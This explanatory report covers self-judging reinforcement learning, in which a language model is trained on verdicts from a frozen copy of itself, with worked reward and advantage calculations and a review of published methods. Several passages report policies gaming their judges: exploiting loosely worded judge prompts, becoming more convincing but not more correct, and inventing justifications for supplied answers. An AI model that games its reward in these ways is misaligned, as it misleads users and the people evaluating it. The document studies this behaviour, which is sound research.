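# Self-judging reinforcement learning: training a language model on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself

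## What it means for a model to reward itself

Self-judging reinforcement learning trains a language model without an answer key. The model answers questions, a copy of it saved before training began grades the answers, and a learning algorithm makes answers with good grades more likely.

In the puzzle Countdown, the solver combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, the target is 19, and the model writes eight answers. Two are (7 × 3) − 2 and one is (7 × 2) + 5, all correct. Four are (5 × 3) + 7 − 2, which equals 20, and the last is the sum of all four numbers, which is 17. The saved copy receives the puzzle with one answer at a time and replies "correct" or "incorrect", without a solution to compare against. Suppose it accepts the three correct answers and, by mistake, the one that equals 17. Each accepted answer gets a reward of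 1 and each rejected answer gets 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the four accepted answers more likely and the other four less likely. The process repeats with the next puzzle and eight new answers.

The puzzle comes from *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), in which Simonds, Lopez and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using a judge of this kind. Countdown suited the experiment because a short program can do the sums, so the researchers could check the judge's verdicts throughout training. The method is meant for tasks where no such program exists.

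### Policy, reward, update

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the terms used for language models. A language model writes text one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Together, these draws define a probability π(y | x) for every possible answer y to a prompt x. The *policy* is this distribution over answers for the model being trained. The *reward* r(x, y) is a number that scores an answer, usually once it is complete.

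A reinforcement learning update changes the weights θ in proportion to the product of two things:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

As Lambert explains, the gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer y more likely. The number A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the answer did than average. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. To compute A, GRPO, a method common in training for mathematics and code, samples a group of answers to the same prompt from the policy. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

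In the puzzle, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the accepted answers get an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1. The incorrect answer that sums to 17 gets the same +1 as the correct answers, because the update uses only the judge's marks. If the judge had accepted all eight answers, every reward would have equaled the mean and the policy would have learned nothing from the puzzle.

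Pursuing reward without restraint can wreck a model. The textbook's chapter on the subject in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and reasoning that reads well and ends in extremely wrong answers. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, which turns the goal of training into

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

The KL term is the average of log(πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model πref have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are improbable under the reference model. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily. The reference model is normally a copy of the policy saved before training, so the same copy can also serve as the judge. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched the penalty off.

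An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade answers. Its verdict may be a plain yes or no, as in the puzzle, or a finer-grained score. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask an evaluator questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use the probability of a positive reply as the reward. A judge is *reference-free* if it is given the question and the answer but no correct solution. *Ground truth* is the correct answer or an exact check, such as the program that does the sums. Comparing a judge's verdicts with ground truth gives its *true-positive rate*, the share of correct answers it accepts (three out of three in the puzzle), and its *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts (one out of five).

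### Why do without labels

Training on ground truth works very well where it exists. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) credits it with much of the recent progress of reasoning models in mathematics, coding and science. But somebody has to supply the correct answers, and human judgement is expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert adds, human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Bias is a particular problem in a reward because a consistent error pushes the policy in the same direction at every update, whereas random errors tend to cancel out over many updates.

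Many tasks also lack a practical automatic check. Simonds and colleagues give the example of designing an M4 bolt. An engineer can easily see whether a bolt meets its specification, but writing comprehensive rules for a program to check would take far too long. They make a similar point about agents that operate ordinary software, for which developers now have to build special training environments. Some questions are too hard for people to answer reliably, and He and colleagues argue that trustworthy ground truth becomes harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields.

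The developer of a small model can use a stronger model as the judge, and often does, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) saw AI supervision as a possible way to oversee systems beyond human level, provided that the supervisor's capability keeps pace with that of the system it supervises and that the supervisor stays aligned with its designers' intentions. A frozen copy meets the capability condition only at the start of training, when it is exactly as capable as the policy, and it falls behind if the training succeeds.

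A useful judge need not be stronger than the model it trains, which also weakens the argument that the strongest model has to judge itself because no stronger judge exists. In one experiment by Simonds and colleagues, GPT-4o graded a policy that started at 50% on a test of integration problems. The policy improved even though GPT-4o itself scored 42% on that test. The developer of the strongest model could therefore use another developer's weaker model as the judge. A saved copy still has the advantages that it is available for any model and doesn't bring in a second developer's system.

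### Four sources of reward

Reports of "self-rewarding" models cover quite different arrangements, and much depends on which one an experiment used.

With *ground truth*, the reward comes from a known answer or an exact check. With an *external judge*, it comes from a different model. According to *JURY-RL* (2026), using an external judge reduces the risk that the policy merely reinforces its existing answers, but the judge's verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded and the reply is sampled, it adds considerable computation, and its biases can pass into the policy. With a *frozen judge*, the reward comes from a copy of the initial model whose weights stay fixed. The judge and policy start as the same network and differ only in their prompts, since the policy has to solve the puzzle and the judge has to assess a solution.

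The remaining source is any signal that changes as the policy changes. A *live judge* is the policy grading its own answers with its current weights. Other signals of this kind are *intrinsic rewards*, which involve no judging step at all. Majority vote gives 1 to every answer that agrees with the most common one in the group and 0 to the rest. In the puzzle it would have rewarded the four answers that come to 20 and none of the correct ones. Confidence rewards score how sure the policy is while it writes, for instance by the negative of its average entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next pieces of text:

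r(x, y) = −(1/|y|) Σt H(πθ(· | x, y<t))

Here |y| is the length of the answer and y<t is the part already written. The reward goes up as the policy becomes more confident, whether or not its answer is correct.

A self-reward can be fixed or can change during training, whether or not it involves judging. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, lists log πbase(y | x), the log-probability that the base model gives to an answer, as a self-reward. This is a confidence score rather than a judgment, but it stays the same for a given answer if the base model doesn't change. A live judge may give the same answer a higher mark later in training because training has altered the judge.

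Published classifications define these categories differently from this report, which makes results easy to misread. The survey defines self-reward as feedback from the policy itself without added rules or outside models, which covers frozen judges, live judges and majority voting. He and colleagues divide label-free rewards into intrinsic and external ones. They classify self-verification as external, even though it involves no second model, because it relies on an asymmetry between producing an answer and checking it rather than on the policy's confidence or agreement with itself. *JURY-RL* uses "external judge" more narrowly, as this report does, to mean a powerful outside model.

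### From Constitutional AI to a frozen judge

Training on a model's verdicts grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on its predictions. In 2022 Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used a language model instead of people to judge harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness. They wrote about ten principles, had the model pick the less harmful of two answers according to a principle, and trained a preference model on the choices. They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

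In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) were the first to test whether AI labels could replace human ones. The AI labels came from an external judge much larger than the policy. On summarisation, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model before reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. On helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%. The researchers also tried dropping the reward model and having a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. In their dialogue experiment with this method, the rater was the same checkpoint as the initial policy, so it was effectively a frozen judge.

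*Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds its method, RLC, on that arrangement. RLC needs only unlabelled questions and a prompt that asks the model whether its answer is correct or how good it is, without preference data or a reward model. Because the rewards might shift if the judge changed along with the policy, Pang and colleagues fixed the initial model as judge "to ensure stable training". In the same year, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues) instead let the model under training do the judging. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts Yuan and colleagues' self-judging idea as a baseline for its own method, but uses a frozen copy of the base model, Qwen3.5-9B, as the judge.

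### Two open questions

A frozen judge has the same weights as the policy at the start of training, so it can hold no fact that the policy lacks. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) calls training on majority votes and similar signals "fundamentally self-referential" and instead takes its reward from a model of a different family. He and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that intrinsic rewards concentrate probability on answers the model already favours. The argument for self-judging is that a model may recognise a good answer more reliably than it produces one, in which case its verdicts carry information that its answers alone do not. Pang and colleagues base their method on this claim. Higher test scores do not establish it, because gains in label-free training can also come from spurious rewards or from contamination, where test questions have leaked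 into the model's earlier training data. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points out both possibilities and regards it as unsettled when such training works.

If a judge wrongly accepts one in five of the policy's current wrong answers, that rate can rise during training even though the judge's weights stay fixed. Training moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts, so more of its wrong answers will be of the kind that gets through. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports results from models trained against their own reference-free judgments. On school mathematics problems, with the models' written reasoning suppressed, the share of answers that passed the judge rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. More capable models may make better judges, but they may also become better at finding what a judge overlooks, and Simonds and colleagues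 leave open which ability grows faster.

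## The training loop, step by step

Published methods that train with a frozen judge follow the same cycle as the Countdown example. They differ in the question given to the judge, how much of an answer the judge sees, and how its reply is scored. These choices affect which wrong answers earn a reward.

### One cycle

The RLC method of Pang and colleagues is a simple, complete example. The policy and the judge M* both start as FLAN-T5-Large, a model with 780 million parameters. The questions come from public benchmarks, without their answers. Pang and colleagues pick questions at random and append an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". The policy then samples an answer token by token. Sampling is necessary because a policy that always wrote its most probable answer would never produce a better one for the judge to evaluate.

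Next, the judge receives the question q, the whole answer o and a judging prompt p. The reward is

R(q, o) = φ(M*(p, q, o))

where φ is a rule that turns the judge's reply into a number. For reasoning problems the prompt asks "Is the answer to the question correct?", and φ gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. Summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so for them the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10.

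The update uses PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict the reward, and an answer's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds that prediction. GRPO would use the group's mean in place of the prediction. PPO also limits how much one batch can change the policy. In Pang and colleagues' setup, the objective stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by 20%. They add an entropy bonus to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer too early, and a KL penalty for moving away from the initial model. Training on each task takes 6,000 gradient steps with a batch size of 12.

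The judge's reply enters the update as a number. The gradient runs only through the probability the policy gave its own answer, so the update doesn't change the judge or directly teach the policy to judge. Grading also slows training. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with images and had a frozen copy score eight answers to each question. Training took 1.4 times as long as GRPO with ground truth.

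### Three versions of the reward

Simonds and colleagues at Tufa Labs also use a frozen copy, but their method, RLSR, trains with GRPO and uses only binary verdicts. The policy has to put its solution between answer tags. The trainer gives the judge only the question and the text between the tags, so nothing the policy writes outside them can affect the verdict.

In RLME, the method of Rentschler and Roberts, the judge doesn't write anything. The trainer gives it the problem, the complete solution, the final answer that a small program has extracted from the solution, and a general question such as "Is the answer correct?". It then adds the reply "YES" and reads off the probability that the judge assigns to those tokens. With several judges j and several questions k, the reward is

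r(x, y) = Σj vj Σk wk log pj,k

where pj,k is the probability that judge j gives to the desired reply to question k. The designer sets the weights vj and wk by hand. In the plainest version, with one judge and one question, the reward is just log p(Yes).

| | RLC | RLSR | RLME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | FLAN-T5-Large, 780 million parameters | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Judge | Frozen | Frozen | Live in the main runs, frozen in a comparison |
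| What the judge reads | Question and whole answer | Question and text inside the answer tags | Question, whole solution and extracted answer |
| Reward | 0 or 1, or a score from 1 to 10 | 0 or 1 | Weighted log-probability of "Yes" |
| Update | PPO with entropy bonus and KL penalty | GRPO | A GRPO variant without a KL penalty |

RLME belongs here because its reward formula works equally well with a frozen judge. Rentschler and Roberts tried one and saw little difference in accuracy, though their main results come from a live judge.

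### One group by hand

In the Countdown group of eight, the judge's one mistake gave a wrong answer the same advantage of +1 as the three correct ones. With a perfect check, the rewards would have been three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each correct answer would then have had an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one −0.77.

The table adds a third case, in which the reward is the log-probability of "Yes". The example probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9 for the correct answers, 0.8 for the wrong answer the judge accepts, and 0.1 for the rest. All three cases use the standard GRPO advantage so that the columns are comparable.

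| Answers | Ground truth | Yes/no verdict | Log-probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct, accepted | +1.29 | +1.00 | +1.03 |
| One wrong, accepted | −0.77 | +1.00 | +0.92 |
| Four wrong, rejected | −0.77 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With yes/no verdicts, a quarter of the upward push goes to an answer that ground-truth rewards would have pushed down. The mistake also weakens the push on the correct answers, because their rewards are compared with the mean, which rises from 0.375 to 0.5. Using the log-probability instead takes the judge's uncertainty into account, but this helps only a little here because the judge is fairly confident that the wrong answer is correct.

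The advantage applies to the whole answer. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, the update makes every token in an accepted answer more likely, even those in faulty steps, and every token in a rejected answer less likely, even those in sound steps. To address this, *Grad2Reward* (2026) converts one sparse judgment into denser rewards.

A false acceptance does the most harm on hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted answer then gets an advantage of +2.65, more than twice what a correct answer gets from ground truth in the first group. GRPO is meant to reinforce a rare success on a hard question strongly, but it reinforces a rare mistake by the judge just as strongly. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation,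 because the division weights questions by their difficulty. The one accepted answer would then get +0.875, against +0.5 for an accepted answer in the first group, so the imbalance is smaller but remains. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a frozen copy of the initial policy also supplies training credit, compares each of eight answers with the mean of the other seven. In a group with four acceptances, accepted answers get +0.57 and rejected ones get −0.57.

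### Designing the judge

A yes/no verdict does not distinguish a narrow pass from a clear one. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a recommendation system whose judge is not a frozen copy of the model being trained, gives this coarseness as a reason not to train on the judge's labels directly. The system's developers instead trained a reward model, starting from the judge's weights, to produce continuous scores.

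Finer scores add noise. If all eight answers are correct and the judge's probability of "Yes" varies between 0.97 and 0.99, the variation probably reflects wording more than quality, but dividing by the standard deviation scales it up to advantages of ordinary size. Wu and colleagues, whose frozen judge rates each solution from 0 to 1, found that training on the raw score was often unstable. They explain that scores aren't comparable across questions, so a few high-scoring answers can dominate the updates and pull the policy towards the judge's preferences.

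Their remedy leaves the judge with a minor role. An answer's basic reward is its frequency in the group, which is an intrinsic reward, and the judge's score s only multiplies it by

g(s) = 1 + 0.2 · σ(s − 0.95) − 0.2 · σ(0.40 − s)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Putting in the extremes shows how small the correction is: g(0) is about 0.94 and g(1) about 1.03. Suppose that four of eight solutions reach one answer and three reach another. Even if the judge gives every solution in the larger camp a 0 and every one in the smaller camp a 1, the rewards are 0.47 and 0.39, and the more common answer still wins. In a group of eight, no set of scores can reverse the order of two answers that differ in frequency. The judge can break ties and rank different solutions that reach the same answer. That bounds the harm from a bad verdict, but a good verdict can't rescue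 a correct minority either.

**With or without written reasoning.** To check whether (5 × 3) + 7 − 2 equals 19, a judge has to carry out three operations. A judge that writes out its reasoning can do them one at a time, while one that replies immediately must do all three in a single pass through the network. Written reasoning should therefore make verdicts more accurate on a task like this. It also makes them slower, and the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* gives the computation needed for multi-step judging as its other reason for training a separate reward model. Written reasoning also adds randomness, so two checks of the same answer may end in different verdicts. RLME can compute the exact probability of "Yes" only because its judge replies without writing any reasoning first.

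To save time, Pang and colleagues asked the judge to score summaries "without explanation", and Rentschler and Roberts asked for unexplained verdicts throughout. Neither group reports comparing these verdicts with reasoned ones, so their results don't show how much skipping the reasoning reduces accuracy.

**What the judge may read.** In RLSR, the judge reads only the final expression, which leaves the policy little room to persuade it. This is enough for Countdown, because the expression contains everything needed to check it. In a word problem whose final answer is "12", a judge that saw only the answer would have to solve the problem itself, so judging would be no easier than answering. RLME's judge therefore reads the full solution, where it can look for a faulty step but may also read text written to win its approval.

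A designer can also give the judge information that it would struggle to work out. Rentschler and Roberts wanted shorter solutions, so they added the question "Is the length of the solution between 200 and 500 characters?". Language models count characters poorly, so they used a program to count them and included the result in the prompt. Simonds and colleagues suggest going further by letting the judge, but not the policy, run code. The judge's verdicts could then reflect information that neither model has in its weights.

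The two methods also treat formatting differently. RLME prompts the judge to mark an answer incorrect if formatting makes it impossible to find. In RLSR's integration problems, the judge accepted some correct answers that the checking program couldn't read. Simonds and colleagues regard this as an advantage of language-model judges. It is an advantage if the aim is better integration, but the policy also gets less practice in producing the required format.

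**What to ask.** One general question has to work for every problem in the training set, and its wording matters. For Countdown, Simonds and colleagues went through four prompts, each more explicit than the last, to reduce false acceptances, because the policy learned to exploit the looser ones. They could count false acceptances with the checking program. On a task without one, a designer would need another way to compare prompts, such as a small set of answers graded by people.

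The question put to the judge can also target something other than correctness. In one experiment, Rentschler and Roberts, whose usual judge is the live policy, included the correct answer in each training problem. At test time they supplied a random answer, to see whether the policy would invent a justification for it. Policies trained on ground truth or on "Is the answer correct?" mostly invented one. A policy trained with a question about whether the solution leads logically to its answer, right or wrong, solved over 80% of these problems correctly. Checking the final answer against ground truth couldn't have provided this reward for logical reasoning, because the policy could have passed every time by copying the supplied answer.

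The trainer can use one score per solution or average several. Wu and colleagues sample the judge's score at random, so judging the same solution again might produce a different score. Averaging repeated scores would reduce that noise, but it wouldn't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Correcting those errors requires different questions or different judges. Rentschler and Roberts tried different judges, averaging the log-probabilities of the live policy and three frozen external models. The reward curve became smoother, but in long runs the policy still found answers that most of the judges scored too highly.

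*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* varies the questions and keeps a single frozen judge. Suppose the policy's answers disagree on whether a speaker who says "Nice job" is sincere or sarcastic. The frozen copy writes small tests that favour one reading over the other, such as whether the tone contradicts the words. It then checks each test against the recording and may abstain if the recording doesn't settle it. An answer's score is the share of tests in its favour that hold, minus the share of tests against it that hold. The answer with the highest score receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

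Increasing the number of tests from one to twelve raised the share of correct verdicts from 54% to 69% on a sentiment dataset and from 56% to 66% on a humour dataset. In cases where the frozen copy, asked directly, had preferred a wrong answer to a correct one, using the tests corrected the error 50% of the time on the sentiment data and 43% on the humour data. The same weights can therefore produce better verdicts through tests than through a single direct question. Even with twelve tests, however, about a third of the verdicts were wrong on two-way choices, where guessing would be right about half the time.

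### The target of the training

With a KL penalty, one can write down where the training is heading before it starts. Take a single question x, let π0 be the initial model, and define

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π0(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Putting this into the objective, with π0 as the reference model, turns it into

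E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π0) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term on the right depends on the policy π. That term lowers the objective unless π = π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies the initial model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

With a yes/no reward, every accepted answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β), and every rejected answer gets 1. Suppose the initial model's answers to the Countdown puzzle occur in the same proportions as in the sample: three eighths correct, one eighth wrong but accepted, and the rest rejected. At β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the target policy is correct 66% of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and rejected answers almost disappear, but the target policy is still correct only 75% of the time. Lowering β further can't raise this above 75%, because correct answers and accepted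 wrong ones get the same factor and so stay in their initial ratio of three to one.

Graded rewards do change the balance among accepted answers, sometimes drastically. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-rated answer over the lower one by exp(10), or about 22,000. With a fixed graded reward, the target would give nearly all its probability to whatever the judge rates highest, even if the margin is slight and the initial model hardly ever writes that answer. The value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward, because the same β is a much weaker restraint on a score from 1 to 10 than on one from 0 to 1.

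For RLME's reward, exp(r/β) is p(Yes) raised to the power 1/β. If Rentschler and Roberts had used a KL penalty with β = 1, the target would have been π0(y | x) · p(Yes | x, y), normalised, which is the initial model's distribution over answers conditioned on a Yes verdict. Their loss has no KL penalty, so the objective always favours a higher p(Yes), and in practice the length of training limits how far the model drifts. Pang and colleagues' entropy bonus has a milder effect, flattening the target so that answers with low probability under the initial model get somewhat more weight.

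When the judge and the reference model are both frozen, r and π0 don't change, so the target π* stays the same throughout training. Using a live judge changes r, and replacing the reference model changes π0, so either one moves the target. The target can also move when the judge is frozen. In Wu and colleagues' method, the reward depends on how often the current policy gives each answer. With comparative tests, it depends on which rival answers are in the group. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, because it rescales the reward according to how often the judge accepts the policy's current answers. The formula is exact when r and π0 are fixed but only approximate for these variants, and real training may stop well short of the target.

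Because the target is fixed, one could also sample from π* without any training, by drawing answers from the initial model and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). With a yes/no judge and a small β, this amounts to drawing until the judge accepts. Training builds this filter into the weights, so the model can answer at once instead of drafting and checking. Pang and colleagues count this as the method's advantage over revising answers at the time of use. The target is better than the initial model only if the answers that pass the filter are better on average than all the answers drawn.

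## What the gap between judging and producing is, and why it can drive learning

One can measure whether the accepted answers are better on average than all the answers drawn. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the difference between the two averages the *generation-verification gap*.

### The gap as a number

Let f be the model that writes the answers and g the model that judges them. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers over a set of prompts. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J(f) is simply accuracy. The judge gives each answer a score û_g(x, y), and a rule w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting the answers to each prompt gives a new distribution,

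f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y))

and the gap is the improvement in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In self-judging, f and g are the same model. The choice of w depends on the training method. If w(s) = exp(s/β), the reweighted distribution is the target π* of training with a KL penalty, so the gap is what training would gain if it reached its target. If w is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the reweighting is a filter.

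A ten-point gain is harder to achieve at 85% accuracy than at 20%, because there is less room to improve and the remaining errors tend to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain by the difference between the best possible quality and the policy's average quality, then average the results over prompts.

They give three conditions for improvement. The policy's answers to a prompt must vary in quality, since a policy that always writes the same answer leaves the judge nothing to choose from. The judge's scores must be informative, which means that the gap is positive. And the update must reproduce the reweighted distribution faithfully. If the updated model's average quality is within ε of that distribution's, then

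J(updated model) − J(f) ≥ gap(f, g) − ε

The updated model can also improve by more than the gap, for reasons unrelated to judging. In an experiment by Song and colleagues on school mathematics, two models did better after one round of training than their own filtered answers had, because they had learned to put the answer in the format the test required. Song and colleagues therefore measure self-improvement by the gap rather than by the change in test scores after training.

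### When the gap is positive

Suppose the policy is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66

The gap is 36 points. Since the policy had 70 points of room for improvement, the relative gap is 0.51.

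For a policy with accuracy p and a judge with true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR, the same calculation gives

gap = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts. As long as the judge accepts some answers and the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, everything in the formula except TPR − FPR is positive. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Similarly, with graded scores, the gap on any one prompt is positive exactly when the weights correlate positively with quality.

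The formula does not include the judge's own accuracy on the questions, so a weak solver can be a useful judge as long as its errors differ enough from the policy's. For example, a judge might solve each question itself, succeed only 10% of the time, and accept an answer only if it matches its own. Its true-positive rate is then 10%. If wrong answers are so scattered that the judge matches only 3% of the policy's wrong ones, filtering still raises accuracy from 30% to 59%. If both models tend to make the same mistake and the judge matches 15% of the wrong answers, accuracy falls to 22%.

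The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide too. The judge in the main example gives the right verdict 83% of the time. A stricter judge that accepts three of the 30 correct answers and none of the wrong ones is right only 73% of the time, but every answer it accepts is correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares judges by the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, which is the gap for a yes/no filter. Across 144 pairings of solver and judge, this number predicted how much accuracy improved when the solver kept trying, up to ten times, until the judge accepted an answer.

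The two rates must also be measured on answers to the same question. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, and the judge accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one. Pooled over both questions, the judge's true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%, even though its verdicts only distinguish the easy question from the hard one. Within each question's group of answers, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO has no signal to train on.

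Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding condition for GRPO itself. In their simplified model, accuracy p on a question changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (TPR − FPR) / σ · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy rises if TPR exceeds FPR, stays put if they are equal, and falls if FPR is higher. Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters to write Python programs, corrupted the rewards by set amounts, and found the predicted reversal where the two rates are equal.

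Their model also implies that a noisy judge only slows learning down, and that accuracy eventually approaches 100% as long as TPR exceeds FPR. This requires the judge to err at random, so that each new verdict adds evidence. In the Countdown example, the target policy could not get past 75% because the judge kept making the same errors. In the main example, random errors mean that every round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, so accuracy goes from 30% to 66%, 90% and 98%. If the judge instead always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers, the second round removes none of them and accuracy stays at 66%. The judge now accepts every remaining answer, correct or wrong, so the gap is zero.

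*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives some evidence on errors that were not added deliberately. Its rewards came from software tests that passed some faulty programs but still separated correct programs from faulty ones on average. As the theory predicts, faulty programs that passed did not become more common during training in any of the three families studied. But in two of the three, their share stayed flat instead of shrinking. The study does not establish why. Consistent errors would explain it, and the mistaken rewards were indeed concentrated on tasks that could be identified in advance.

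The gap depends on both the policy and the judge, so it can disappear while the judge stays the same. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), who use live majority votes as rewards in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accordingly expect progress only while the gap remains positive.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that models judge better than they produce may mean that checking an answer takes less work than producing one, that a model scores higher on tests of judging than on tests of producing, or that a model's judgements improve its own answers. Training needs the third to be true. The first two make it more plausible but don't guarantee it.

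How quickly an answer can be checked depends on the task. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but nobody has a fast general method for solving large ones. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call such gaps computational, and distinguish them from factual gaps, between recognising a fact and recalling it, and from aesthetic gaps, as when a reader admires prose they could never have written. A quick check helps only if the model can carry it out. On small Sudokus, Song and colleagues found a substantial gap only in the largest models.

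Scores on judging and producing tests are hard to compare because they have different baselines. Guessing gets 50% on balanced yes/no questions and close to nothing on open ones. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 90% of the proposed answers are wrong, a judge has to score above 90% to show any skill. Judging scores also depend on how plausible the wrong answers are, since "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana".

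In self-judged training, the judge is applied to the policy's own wrong answers, so a high score on a test with other people's wrong answers doesn't guarantee a gap. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly but scores 90% on such a test, accepting 90% of correct answers and rejecting 90% of wrong ones. If it also accepts 90% of its own wrong answers, only 30% of the answers it accepts are correct, and the gap is zero. There can also be a gap when the judge is less accurate than the policy. If a policy is right 90% of the time and its judge accepts 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the judge's verdicts are right only 62% of the time, but 96% of the accepted answers are correct.

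The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as the premise that a model is strictly better at verifying than at generating, and objects that this isn't true everywhere. The objection is fair, but self-training doesn't require so strong a premise. A model that is worse at judging than at answering can still improve if its verdicts favour its correct answers.

### The objection from information theory

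A frozen judge has the policy's initial weights, so how could the policy end up with more knowledge than it had at the start?

The formal version of this objection uses the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem stating that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let X be the correct answers, θ0 the initial weights and θt the weights after t updates. If the training questions reveal nothing further about X, then

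I(X; θt) ≤ I(X; θ0)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the theorem to models that train on their own output. Without a persistent signal from outside, it argues, the loop cannot systematically add information, and in practice it loses some at each round.

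That paper counts a fixed verifier that is independent of the model's current state as an outside signal. A frozen copy only partly qualifies. Its verdicts don't depend on the current weights, so they can restore information the policy has lost during training, and the information in θt can increase from one update to the next. But the copy's weights are θ0, so the information in θt can never exceed what was in θ0.

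The theorem is correct, but it limits information, whereas a test measures performance. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so someone who knows the number gains no information, in the theorem's sense, from being told the factors, but they are saved the work of finding them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that classical information theory misses this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper shows that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited power. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and its own play.

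The comparison with AlphaZero makes self-judging look better than it is, because the rules of a game determine exactly who has won, while a frozen judge's verdicts can be wrong. Finzi and colleagues also caution that the structure a model extracts from data need not be useful for any particular task. Their reply applies best to questions like the Countdown puzzle, where the numbers and the rules of arithmetic already determine which answers are correct. It doesn't help with a historical date the model has never encountered, because computation alone can't produce the date.

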